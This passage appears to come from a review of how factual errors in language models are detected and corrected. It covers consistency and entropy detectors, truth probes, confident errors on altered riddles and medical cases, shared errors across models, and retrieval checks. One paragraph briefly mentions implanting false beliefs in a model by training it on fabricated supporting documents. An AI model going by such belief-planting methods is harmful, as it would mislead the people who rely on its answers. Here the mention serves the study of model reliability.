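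They then calculated four detection scores, including perplexity and entropy, and averaged them for each model. On TruthfulQA, none of the four differed significantly between right and wrong answers, but all four differed between answers that stayed the same and answers that changed with the prompt. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that such methods detect consistency, not correctness. This is too strong for the other two tests in their main analysis, where right and wrong answers also differed in six of eight comparisons. Comparing 16 pairs of averages may also miss information in the individual scores. Still, the detectors did worst on TruthfulQA, which was written to elicit popular falsehoods.

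Tong and colleagues compared several families of detectors on a set of benchmarks and found that none was best on all of them. They argue that different errors call for different detectors. When a model lacks a fact, its answers tend to vary, so measures of uncertainty can catch the error. Tong and colleagues consider comparison with outside evidence the most direct check for falsehoods the model has learned.

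### A monitoring example

An invented example shows how these errors combine in practice. An assistant gives 1,000 answers, and a detector samples each question ten times and flags the answer if fewer than eight samples agree with it. All the numbers below, including the error rates, are illustrative:

| Questions about | Right answers | Wrong answers | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged |
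|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar facts | 680 | 20 | 34 (5%) | 10 (50%) |
| Obscure facts | 80 | 120 | 48 (60%) | 102 (85%) |
| Popular misconceptions | 60 | 40 | 6 (10%) | 4 (10%) |
| All topics | 820 | 180 | 88 | 116 |

The detector catches 116 of the 180 errors (64%). Of the 796 answers it passes, 64 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 18% to 8%. But the detector misses 36 of the 40 popular falsehoods. Popular falsehoods make up 22% of all errors and 56% of those that reach users. The detector also flags 48 of the 80 correct answers about obscure facts.

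An operator whose reviewers see only flagged answers may not notice the errors the detector misses. The reviewers find 116 errors, of which only 4 are popular falsehoods, and could easily conclude that misconceptions are a minor problem.

A stricter threshold helps only a little. If the detector required all ten samples to agree, it would flag a myth that the model gives with probability 0.97 about 26% of the time. It would also flag a correct answer that the model gives with probability 0.6 more than 99% of the time.

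Improving the model can make the detector look worse. Suppose a new version halves the errors about obscure facts, from 120 to 60, and nothing else changes, including the share of each kind of error that the detector flags. The detector now catches 65 of the remaining 120 errors, or 54%, because the errors it catches best have become rarer. Tan and colleagues' results on model size suggest that something like this may happen in practice.

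The example assumes that the assistant repeats a popular falsehood in 4% of its answers. An assistant that rejects most myths would do so less often, and a larger share of the errors the detector missed would be of other kinds, such as confident guesses from a pattern.

### How often do current models guess?

Published "hallucination rates" for leading models instead measure how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models independently, includes such a rate in its AA-Omniscience test of factual knowledge. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined.

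| Model | Hallucination rate | Month reported (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | October |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | October |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% | October |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% | November |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | November |

The October figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November ones from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Each rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not among all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% rate applies to the other 42%, and about 5% of all its responses were wrong. Both sets of figures use a revised test that leaves out the public questions and those that had become too easy, so earlier rates aren't directly comparable.

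A model's decision to answer depends on its willingness to guess as well as its certainty, so these rates don't measure internal confidence. Suppose two models each have a confidence of 0.3 in every answer they would get wrong. If one declines to answer below 0.2 and the other below 0.4, the first has a hallucination rate of 100% and the second a rate of zero. Most of the errors behind a high rate may therefore be uncertain guesses, which semantic entropy could catch. A model with a low rate may still repeat popular falsehoods, since it has no reason to decline when it is certain of a myth.

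## What happens to confidence on unfamiliar questions and wording?

A confidence-based detector can make two opposite errors on unfamiliar material. The model may have low confidence in a true statement because people rarely word it that way or rarely write about its subject. It may also have high confidence in a wrong answer because a new question resembles a well-known one.

### Two senses of "out-of-distribution"

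Researchers call material *out-of-distribution* when it is unlike the data a system was trained on. A language model and its detector usually have different training data, so material can be out-of-distribution for one but not the other. For example, "In France, the city of Paris is" is out-of-distribution for the model because it states a familiar fact in a word order that is rare in pretraining text. A plainly worded question about skin rashes is not out-of-distribution for the model, but it is for a detector trained only on arithmetic problems.

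A sentence can be unusual for the model but not for the detector, or the reverse. For example, if a researcher trains a detector on sentences in the odd word order, the Paris sentence becomes ordinary for the detector but is still unusual for the model.

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on TruthfulQA to detect truthfulness from the hidden states of LLaMA 2 7B. It classified new TruthfulQA examples with 82% accuracy, but averaged only 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Asking the model whether an answer was correct gave about 63% accuracy in both settings. When they trained the probe on more than 40 datasets, it reached about 70% on kinds of task it had not been trained on. About ten examples per dataset were enough, so the variety of the training data mattered more than the amount.

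The result also depends on which layer of the network a probe reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were almost perfect on the original kind of statement, but they almost always scored false negated statements above true ones, giving an AUROC near zero. Probes in the middle layers worked on both kinds. The early-layer probes may have learned only whether the two names are associated.

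### Rewording statements while keeping track of the truth

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller and colleagues studied text that is unusual for the model. They trained and tested their probes on the same kind of reworded text so that a mismatch between the two would not affect the results. If a probe still did badly, they took this as evidence that the model's own representation of truth had weakened.

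They took true and false statements from four datasets and altered them in several ways. Some versions had between one and five typing errors, and others had stray punctuation marks as often as every five characters. Another version imitated the word order of Yoda, the *Star Wars* character. They also machine-translated the statements into French and Spanish, and negated them, which reverses whether they are true.

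They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its *perplexity*, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the statement's token probabilities. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about each token was, on average, the same as if ten tokens were equally likely. For the OLMo models, whose training text is public, they compared perplexity with how often the statements' word sequences appear in that text. The correlation across the versions of one dataset was −0.69, so perplexity is a reasonable but imperfect substitute for counting those sequences.

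Perplexity is calculated from teacher-forced probabilities, so those probabilities must fall as perplexity rises, whether or not the statement is true. Haller and colleagues tested whether scores designed to detect truth also deteriorate. They used P(True) and two probes that read the hidden states, one linear and one a small neural network. On the original statements in a simple true-or-false dataset, all three had AUROCs of at least 0.96 in Llama 3.1 8B. Their AUROCs fell as perplexity rose, with slopes of −0.64 for P(True) and −0.43 and −0.46 for the two probes.

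A slope of zero would mean that unfamiliar wording made no difference. The more negative the slope, the faster a method loses its ability to separate true from false as the wording becomes less familiar. The paper calls the slopes standardised, which would normally mean that with a slope of −0.64, AUROC falls by 0.64 standard deviations when perplexity rises by one standard deviation. With a single predictor, such a slope can't go below −1, yet the paper's appendix lists one of −5.30. The units are therefore unclear, so the slopes are best used to compare methods and models, and −0.64 shouldn't be read as a fall of 0.64 in AUROC itself.

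Those comparisons vary a lot. With the neural-network probe on the same dataset, the slope was −0.07 for Gemma 3 4B and −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B. P(True) was the least robust method in the 8B Llama but the most robust in the 70B one, where its slope was −0.37. A flat slope isn't necessarily a good sign, because a score that hardly separates true from false at the start can't get much worse at it.

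### Does the model lose track of facts that it knows?

Separation declined just as fast on questions the model had answered correctly. Haller and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the original wording of MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, and selected the questions it got right. AUROCs were higher on this subset than on the full set, but the slopes were similar, at −0.67 on the subset and −0.59 on the full set for P(True), and −0.67 and −0.53 for the neural-network probe. Missing knowledge therefore can't explain the decline, although the model answered only the original versions and may have got some of the reworded questions wrong.

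Familiarity doesn't explain all of the study's results. Translation made true and false statements much harder to separate without measurably raising perplexity. Probes trained on negated statements performed no worse, despite the failures on negated text that Poulis and colleagues describe. The model evidently represents the truth of negated statements, but a probe trained only on affirmative ones doesn't detect it.

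Subjects better covered in the training text weren't more robust. Questions about American history had a low perplexity of 6.3 and a steep slope of −1.80, while those about electrical engineering had a perplexity of 19.3 and a slope of only −0.20. Haller and colleagues suggest that more text about a subject may do little to make a model's knowledge of it robust. The comparison is rough, because the history questions were more than ten times as long, and the engineering questions started with an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.81 for history.

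A falling AUROC doesn't show whether confidence in true statements fell or confidence in false ones rose. AUROC can also stay the same when both fall. Suppose a true statement scores 0.8 and a false one 0.2 in ordinary wording, and typing errors change the scores to 0.3 and 0.1. The AUROC for the misspelled pair is still 1 because the true statement still scores higher, but a detector that flags everything below 0.5 now flags both statements. This problem arises when the same detector is used on ordinary and unusual wording. Haller and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each version of the text, so their figures would not show it.

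There is more direct evidence that models readily stop classifying true statements about unfamiliar things as true. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked 21 open models whether statements about cities, drugs and word meanings were true, false or neither. They then repeated the questions with 100 other statements added to the prompt. Some prompts contained well-known fiction, such as the location of Bikini Bottom, and others contained invented names, such as a city called Norminsk.

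The invented names were generally more disruptive. Models often stopped accepting more than half of the true statements they had accepted before. The statements they stopped accepting tended to be ambiguous, technical or about obscure concepts, as one would expect if acceptance depended on familiarity. But the researchers found these themes by having another language model describe clusters of statements, and they measured the models' choices rather than their confidence. A page of meaningless names might also give a model some evidence that an obscure word is invented.

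### Training models to predict their own accuracy

A detector can learn to predict where a model tends to go wrong, but this ability transfers poorly to unfamiliar questions. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the correct option. They added a linear probe to each model and trained it together with part of the network. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the researchers held out whole topics for testing.

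Before training, the percentages the models stated had almost no correlation with their accuracy on the test topics (0.04). After training, the correlation between the probe's output and accuracy was 0.73. Some of the improvement may come from using a probe instead of asking for the prediction in words, since both the training and the way of getting the prediction changed.

Yax and colleagues then asked what the trained confidence was following. One possibility was accuracy itself. Another was how concentrated the model's answers were, which they measured as

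$$\text{concentration} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the $M$ options. An even spread gives 0 and complete certainty gives 1. If a model puts 0.9 on one of four options and splits the rest evenly, the concentration is 0.69 whether that option is right or wrong. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option, is 0.9 in the first case and about 0.03 in the second.

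For Qwen3.5 9B, the answer depended on the subject:

| Trained and tested on | Correlation of confidence with accuracy | Correlation of confidence with concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The medical test covered eyes, skin and physiology, none of which were training topics. The arithmetic test used easy multiplication, and the training set included harder multiplication and easy addition, so the test questions closely resembled the training ones. When Yax and colleagues gave science and medical questions to the models trained on arithmetic, confidence followed concentration instead of accuracy. The further a question was from the training examples, the more closely confidence tended to follow concentration rather than accuracy (a correlation of 0.49 across individual questions).

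The models do not simply copy this signal from their output probabilities. When the probe was placed in the middle of the network, confidence in the medical answers still followed concentration more closely than accuracy, but the near-perfect tracking of accuracy on arithmetic largely disappeared. Models learned to follow concentration early in training. They learned how accurate they were on particular training questions only later, and this did not carry over to new science and medical topics.

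### Why reliably wrong answers receive high confidence

On many medical questions, Qwen3.5 9B gave almost no probability to the correct option because it consistently chose the same wrong one. Confidence on these questions was often high. The training objective helps explain this, because it penalises the squared difference between predicted and actual accuracy. If the model can't distinguish the questions in a group, it minimises the penalty by predicting the group's average accuracy for each of them.

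Suppose a model answers 100 questions on an unfamiliar topic and puts nearly all its probability on one option each time. It is right on 85 and wrong on 15. If it can't distinguish the two groups, its best prediction of its accuracy is 0.85 for every question, including the 15 where its real accuracy is close to zero.

The same reasoning explains why Qwen3.5 9B never predicted an accuracy below 25% on the four-option medical questions, although its actual accuracy was often far lower. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options has an accuracy of 25%. To predict a lower accuracy, Qwen3.5 9B would have to recognise questions that it usually gets wrong, and it learned to do this only for questions in or near its training set.

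Yax and colleagues point out that a model trained on inaccurate text may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and that both may produce the same internal signal. A model could pick up such a belief from a popular falsehood, although they did not measure how often any claim occurs in text. Their trained detectors do not compare several samples as semantic entropy does, but they therefore share its weakness of missing errors that a model makes consistently. Yax and colleagues also tested fairly small models on multiple-choice questions without step-by-step reasoning, so larger models that reason first might behave differently.

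### Familiar questions with new answers

In an old riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse's name. If he leaves on Monday instead, there is no riddle, because Monday is three days after Friday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) made 30 pairs like this, each with a riddle and an altered version that isn't one. They tested nine models on them, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with extended reasoning turned off.

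| | Original riddles | Altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% correct | 50.7% correct |
| 100 people | 50.5% correct | 80.5% correct |

About 91% of the models' errors on the altered versions came from looking for a trick that was no longer there.

The researchers also tested whether the models had memorised the riddles, by giving them the first 40% of each original and asking them to continue it word for word. The more accurately a model could do this, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. These opposite effects are stronger evidence of memorisation than the overall drop in accuracy, which might only mean that models do badly on plain questions written as riddles.

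Earlier puzzle experiments had similar results. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) made famous puzzles trivially easy with small changes, and models' wrong answers often matched the solution to the original. All the models did better when the same easy problem appeared in a different setting. They were capable of solving it, and the unfamiliar wording helped because it no longer prompted the old solution. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 altered versions of 25 well-known logic puzzles. Eleven models solved the originals almost perfectly but did worse than people on the altered versions, often repeating memorised solutions that no longer applied.

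Ordinary exam questions may show a milder form of the same dependence. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), six models lost accuracy when questions were worded indirectly, and the losses were largest in law and ethics, two of the subjects whose exam questions appeared most often on the web. With only about 17 questions per subject, chance could easily have affected which subjects had the largest losses.

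### Do models stay confident when the question changes?

Most of these experiments measured accuracy rather than confidence. A model that gives the old solution might assign it a probability of 0.95 or 0.4, and a detector that looks for low confidence would flag only the second.

In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) measured models' confidence on 100 medical questions they wrote to contain familiar cues but have an unusual answer. One describes a patient who takes a blood thinner, which normally raises the risk of bleeding in the brain, but who has no brain. DeepSeek-R1, the best model tested, was right 52% of the time, compared with an average of 66% for five physicians. The researchers asked the models each question 15 times and measured confidence by the agreement between the answers.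 The four best models were all overconfident, and smaller models were more so.

Kim and colleagues' method probably exaggerates the overconfidence. They set the sampling temperature to zero where they could, which removes most of the randomness, and varied the patient's age by up to ten days to produce different runs. A model could therefore give the same answer 15 times even if its probabilities were split fairly evenly between answers. The models also date from around the end of 2024.

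*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of a familiar case with 5,383 pairs of medical cases in which a small change to the symptoms changes the correct diagnosis. Its main measure is the share of correctly diagnosed original cases for which the model repeats the same diagnosis on the altered case. Leading models diagnosed the originals well but often made this mistake. In more than 35% of its errors, GPT-5 ignored the decisive symptom. Missing knowledge of the original disease can't explain the repeated diagnoses, because the measure only includes pairs where the model got the original right. The measure doesn't include confidence.

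A multiple-choice question can also look familiar but have no correct name among its options. When Abdallah and colleagues made "none of the above" the right choice, models selected it only 11% of the time and chose the most popular name 34% of the time. A detector that compares only the probabilities of the listed names would be especially misleading here, because it would still favour one of them even though all are wrong.

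Confidence sometimes falls when a familiar item changes. *Pun Unintended* (2025) tested whether models could recognise that puns with substituted words were no longer puns. The models' results varied more between runs on these altered puns than on genuine puns or random sentences, which the paper takes as a sign of lower confidence. In such cases, a detector based on disagreement between runs could catch some of the errors.

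A model's judgment of its own ability is also unstable. *Mirage of Mastery* (2025) found that, in more than 45% of cases, a slight alteration to a task changed a model's judgment of whether it could do the task. The paper attributes this to memorised solutions, but the changed judgments alone don't establish the cause.

### What a frequency account predicts

If confidence depends on how often similar text appeared in pretraining, the direction of the failure should depend on what the new material resembles:

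| Case | Example | Predicted confidence | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true statement in unusual wording | "In France, the city of Paris is." | Low | The detector flags a true statement |
| A true statement about an obscure subject | The protein STARD10 transfers lipids. | Low | The detector flags a true statement |
| A well-known question with a changed detail | The cowboy rides out on Monday. | High for the old answer | The detector passes an error |
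| A question with no useful precedent | A stranger's birthday | Low for every answer | None, if the model is guessing |

The third prediction requires the model to respond to the altered riddle partly as if it were the original. It doesn't follow from string frequency, because the altered riddle may never have appeared in the training text. Suppose the horse is the answer in 95% of texts containing the original riddle and in none containing ordinary questions about dates. If the original riddle has 80% of the weight in the model's answer and the ordinary questions have 20%, the model gives the horse a probability of 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. If changing the day reduces the riddle's weight to 20%, the probability falls to 0.19.

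This flexibility is a weakness of the account, because researchers could explain low confidence after the fact by saying that the altered question was unfamiliar, and high confidence by saying that it resembled a familiar one. To predict confidence in advance, they need to measure the resemblance separately, as Fascendini and colleagues did when they tested whether models could recite the original riddles. Researchers could then compare the probability of the horse answer before and after the change from Friday to Monday. A frequency account predicts that this probability will fall least for the riddles a model can recite best.

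## Can confidence be corrected for frequency?

Using counts of how often names appear together makes confidence scores more accurate on ordinary questions, but it can make a popular falsehood harder to catch. Researchers have also caught some confident errors by asking a second model, by checking whether an answer fits related facts, and by looking for evidence outside the model. Only outside evidence offers much protection against a falsehood that most text repeats, and only if the source is more reliable than the training text.

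### Recalibrating with popularity

Ni and colleagues trained a small neural network to estimate the chance that a language model's answer is right. Its inputs are the language model's original confidence and up to three popularity scores: the sitelink counts of the subject and the answer, and their co-occurrence. For each language model and each set of questions (films, songs or birthplaces), they marked the answers right or wrong, fitted the network on half of them and tested it on the other half. If a language model got fewer than 25% or more than 75% of the questions right, they first discarded answers until there were equal numbers of right and wrong ones.

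Training minimises

$$-\sum_i \left[\, y_i \ln P_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-P_i) \,\right],$$

where $P_i$ is the network's estimate for answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An estimate of 0.9 for a wrong answer costs 2.30, while an estimate of 0.25 costs 0.29, so the network learns to lower its estimate for the kinds of answer that are often wrong.

These are the averages over six models and three sets of questions. The last column shows how often a cut-off on the score correctly sorted answers into right and wrong:

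| Score | Mean confidence in wrong answers | ECE | AUROC | Sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 0.765 | 0.356 | 0.839 | 77.1% |
| Confidence rescaled by isotonic regression | 0.305 | 0.038 | 0.837 | 77.1% |
| Network using confidence alone | not given | 0.052 | 0.840 | 77.1% |
| Network using confidence and co-occurrence | 0.265 | 0.050 | 0.877 | 82.6% |
| Network using confidence and all three popularity scores | 0.254 | 0.050 | not given | 83.7% |
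| Network using confidence and the model's own popularity estimates | 0.314 | 0.049 | not given | 79.0% |

Most of the improvement in the first two measures comes from isotonic regression, not popularity. The regression replaces each confidence level with the accuracy observed at about that level. This alone lowers the mean confidence in wrong answers to 0.305, because the original scores were far too high at every level. Popularity mainly helps to tell right answers from wrong ones, and isotonic regression can't help with that because it keeps the answers in the same order.

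The benefit varies with the subject. Using all three popularity scores raised the share of answers sorted correctly from 82% to 91% for films, but only from 69% to 72% for birthplaces, where players and cities rarely appear in the same document. A network fitted on one set of questions also helped less on another, where its AUROC was 0.845, against 0.828 for confidence alone.

Looking up the counts requires access to Wikipedia and Wikidata, so Ni and colleagues also had each model estimate the popularity scores itself. These estimates improved sorting by less than a third as much as the real counts did. A model that wrongly connects a director with a film probably also overestimates how often the two names appear together.

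The network doesn't subtract the confidence that an answer owes to its popularity. Right answers share more documents with their subjects than wrong ones do, so it learns to treat co-occurrence as evidence in an answer's favour. A much simpler formula, with invented numbers, shows the effect:

$$P = \sigma\big(3c - 4 + \ln(1+n)\big),$$

where $c$ is the original confidence and $n$ the number of shared documents. Take three answers that all have a confidence of 0.9. A made-up director who shares no documents with the film drops to 0.21, and the real director, with nine shared documents, gets 0.73. A popular falsehood whose terms share 500 documents rises to 0.99.

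Ni and colleagues didn't test popular falsehoods, but even on their questions, co-occurrence can fail to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the less confident half of Llama 3 8B's answers about songs, right answers appeared with the song in about 18 to 20 more documents than wrong answers did. In the most confident quarter, the difference disappeared.

### Asking a second model

A second model can expose an error if it doesn't make the same one. Tan and colleagues gave each question and the first model's answer to another model, the verifier, and trained a probe on the verifier's hidden states. They combined its error score, $s_V$, with the score from a probe on the first model, $s_M$:

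$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,s_M + \lambda\, s_V.$$

If the first model's probe gives an error score of 0.3 and the verifier's gives 0.8, a weight of $\lambda = 0.5$ produces a combined score of 0.55. Tan and colleagues chose the weight that worked best on validation data. The verifier reads each answer only once, whereas earlier methods that compare samples from two models need 10 to 20 extra answers per question.

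On self-consistent errors, adding the verifier raised the AUROC of probes trained and tested on the same dataset by 0.01 to 0.08, to between 0.81 and 0.93. It raised the AUROC of probes tested on a different dataset by 0.05 to 0.10.

Part of this gain may come from using a better model, not just a different one. For Qwen2.5 7B's answers to science questions, the original probe scored 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter verifier raised this to 0.836 with another Qwen model and 0.845 with a Llama model. Larger verifiers raised it further, to 0.879 with Llama 3.1 70B and 0.869 with Qwen2.5 72B. With Qwen2.5 72B, the best weight for the verifier was 1, so the smaller model's own hidden states added nothing.

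Tan and colleagues developed the method after noticing that different models rarely share self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of these errors from Qwen2.5 14B, which suggests that most of them don't come from web myths that both models learned.

That argument rests on only one pair of models, and the larger model may have learned corrections that the smaller one missed. The definition of a self-consistent error is also strict, since all 15 samples must agree. If Llama had a 95% chance of giving the same wrong answer each time, all 15 would agree less than half the time, and the remaining cases wouldn't count as overlap.

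### How often do models share their errors?

Models share far more errors when they choose from fixed options. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

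This also happens outside law. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined a benchmark on which two models choosing wrong options at random would agree a third of the time. The tested models agreed substantially more often, and more accurate models tended to agree more on their errors.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 samples per question. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on a graduate-level science question, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. In a smaller, exploratory comparison, GPT and Claude models also shared wrong answers more often than expected by chance, at least in the two smaller size classes.

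These figures are compatible with the 9.6%. A freely written answer can be wrong in many ways, while a multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong options, and its author may have made one of them especially tempting. Also, the legal and scientific questions weren't chosen because they invite popular misconceptions.

The closest evidence on misconceptions comes from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They had 15 open models judge the same claims from five datasets, including TruthfulQA, and measured how often two models both accepted a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the rate of shared errors is

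$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both will accept the same 9.8% of false claims, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Choosing a less similar pair, with a correlation of 0.26, lowers that share only to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but choosing models that each accept 15% of false claims lowers it to 6.8%.

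Models from different families made less correlated errors than models from the same family, but they shared about as many. With one kind of probe on the models' hidden states, pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another kind, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%. Disagreement between two models exposed only 39% to 43% of the errors made by the more accurate probe.

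When asked for yes-or-no judgments, two models both accepted the same 21.0% of false claims on TruthfulQA, compared with 13.3% across all five datasets. Their errors were about as correlated on TruthfulQA as on average (0.24 and 0.25), so the higher rate of shared errors seems to come mainly from each model accepting more false claims there. Probes reduced the shared error rate on TruthfulQA to 10.2%, but they learned from labelled examples and may have picked up the clues in the wording of the answers.

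A second model gives little protection against a myth that both models have learned, since it will usually accept the first model's answer. The second model helps when it has learned the correction. Its accuracy about misconceptions therefore matters more for catching popular falsehoods than whether it comes from a different developer.

### Does the answer fit related facts?

A model may have learned an isolated fact without learning the facts around it. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked a model where a particular railway in Waldo County, Maine, began. It correctly answered "Belfast" in every sample, but when asked separately, it answered that Belfast is not in Waldo County. They then gave it a text that presented Belfast's location in the county as only a widely repeated claim and cited "verified records" placing Burnham Junction, the other end of the line,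 in the county. The model changed its answer to Burnham Junction, even though both places are in the county.

Xu and colleagues combine the answers to a question and its neighbours into one score:

$$S = p^* \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} p_i\right)^{1/m},$$

where $p^*$ is the share of samples that answer the main question correctly and $p_i$ is the same share for related question $i$. If a model always gets the main question right but gets four related ones right 100%, 90%, 80% and 20% of the time, the score is 0.62. Agreement between samples on the main question would be perfect.

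The researchers wrote about eight related questions for each of 2,000 facts and tested four models with 30 to 32 billion parameters. They kept only the facts that a model had answered correctly in every sample, then added misleading text to the prompt. When the misleading text came from simulated participants in a conversation, accuracy fell by 23% to 29% on the lowest-scoring 35% of facts and by 11% to 19% on the highest-scoring 35%. In a separate trial, several participants gave the same wrong answer on 995 facts that Qwen3 30B had answered correctly in every sample, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

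The score predicts which correct answers a model will keep under pressure. It isn't an error detector, because calculating it requires the correct answers and Xu and colleagues tested it only on facts the models already got right. It is also related to frequency. When another language model rated the facts' popularity on a ten-point scale, high-scoring facts had a median of about 7 and low-scoring ones about 4.

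Without known answers, a detector would have to look for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues tried a simple version with pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. When two models both accepted a false claim, both had also accepted its true counterpart in 30% to 78% of cases, depending on the dataset. These figures come from the models' yes-or-no judgments, corrected for their tendency to say yes. The check can't detect the remaining shared errors, in which at least one model accepted only the false claim.

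A model that believes the brain myth would probably be consistent in this way: it would accept that people use ten percent of their brains and reject that they use nearly all of them. Questions on less closely related facts might reveal a conflict, for instance if the same model also answered that damage to almost any part of the brain has effects. But popular myths often come with supporting claims, such as stories about people who unlocked the unused ninety percent. Slocum and colleagues implanted false claims in models by training them on documents that described evidence for the claims and their consequences. A model trained on such text can be wrong about the related facts too.

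### Looking outside the model

Retrieval gives the model documents to read before it answers. Because searching takes time and irrelevant documents can mislead, many systems search only when the model seems unsure, and so they miss confident errors. Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, use counts from training text to decide instead:

1. Before answering, the system counts how often the names in the question occur in the training text. If the average is below 1,000, it searches Wikipedia.
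2. After each sentence of the answer, a small model extracts the claims as pairs of names with a relation between them, such as a director and his mother.
3. The system counts how many passages of about 1,000 tokens contain both names. If there are none, it searches Wikipedia for the first name and the relation, and the model rewrites the sentence.

When asked who the mother of the director of *Polish-Russian War* was, a model answered "Anna Żuławski". That name never appeared near the director's name in the training text, so the system ran a search and found the correct answer, Małgorzata Braunek.

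On a set of questions that require combining several facts, OLMo 2 13B gave the exact reference answer 41.7% of the time with this method, 28.5% without retrieval and 29.7% with the best competing method. The search covered OLMo 2's own training text of about 4 trillion tokens. The same counts helped models whose training text isn't public, raising GPT-5-chat from 50.1% without retrieval to 59.7%, presumably because the text that different models' developers collect from the web overlaps.

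Min and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers from each of two question sets and found that the check on shared passages flagged only 52% and 47% of the false sentences. In 59% to 68% of the missed ones, the two names occurred together but the stated relation was wrong. Adding a search for the exact phrase that joins the names and the relation raised detection to 81% and 77% but required 39% to 51% more retrievals. These figures come only from wrong answers, so they don't show how many true sentences the stricter check flags. It may flag many, since ordinary sentences often contain word sequences that never occur in the training text.

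Both checks fail for a popular falsehood. The names are common and often occur together, and the exact phrase may occur thousands of times, so the system would never open the Wikipedia page that corrects the claim.

### Counting mentions or weighing sources

A count treats each mention alike, whether it comes from an encyclopedia, a joke or a page copied from another page. To weigh sources, one has to estimate how reliable each is and whether it is independent. Suppose that independent source $i$ is right with probability $r_i$ on questions with two possible answers, and that both answers are equally likely beforehand. The log-odds that an answer is right are then

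$$\sum_{i\ \text{for}} \ln\frac{r_i}{1-r_i} \;-\; \sum_{i\ \text{against}} \ln\frac{r_i}{1-r_i}.$$

In an invented example, 97 web pages, each 60% reliable, repeat a myth that three reference works, each 95% reliable, contradict. If all the sources are independent, the pages contribute 39.3 in natural log-odds for the myth and the reference works contribute 8.8 against it, so the combined evidence strongly favours the myth. If the 97 pages all copied one original, they count as a single source and contribute only 0.4, which reverses the result to odds of about 4,600 to 1 against the myth.

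QuCo-RAG counts mentions to decide when to search, without estimating any of this. Its source is reliable because the collection it searches is Wikipedia. A system that searched the open web for a popular myth might retrieve more pages that repeat it.

Models don't reliably distinguish good documents from bad ones. Xu and colleagues falsely attributed misleading text to an anonymous forum post, a technology blog or the journal *Nature*, and Qwen3 30B lost more accuracy when the supposed source was more authoritative. In tests by Koopman and Zuccon, passages defending psychology myths made most models accept more of the myths, while passages debunking them nearly eliminated acceptance. The effect of retrieval on a popular falsehood therefore depends heavily on which passage the search returns.

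| Remedy | What it needs | What it catches best | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration with popularity | Answers marked right or wrong, and counts for the names | Confident answers with little support in text | Wrong answers with strong co-occurrence, including popular falsehoods |
| A second model | For the cross-model probe, marked answers and access to hidden states | Errors that only one of the models makes | Myths and tempting options that both accept |
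| Related facts | Related questions and, for the score by Xu and colleagues, their answers | Correct answers that a model easily abandons | Falsehoods that fit the model's other answers |
| Outside evidence | A searchable collection that is reliable on the question | Invented connections, and claims that the source contradicts | Popular falsehoods, if counts decide when to search; errors in the source |

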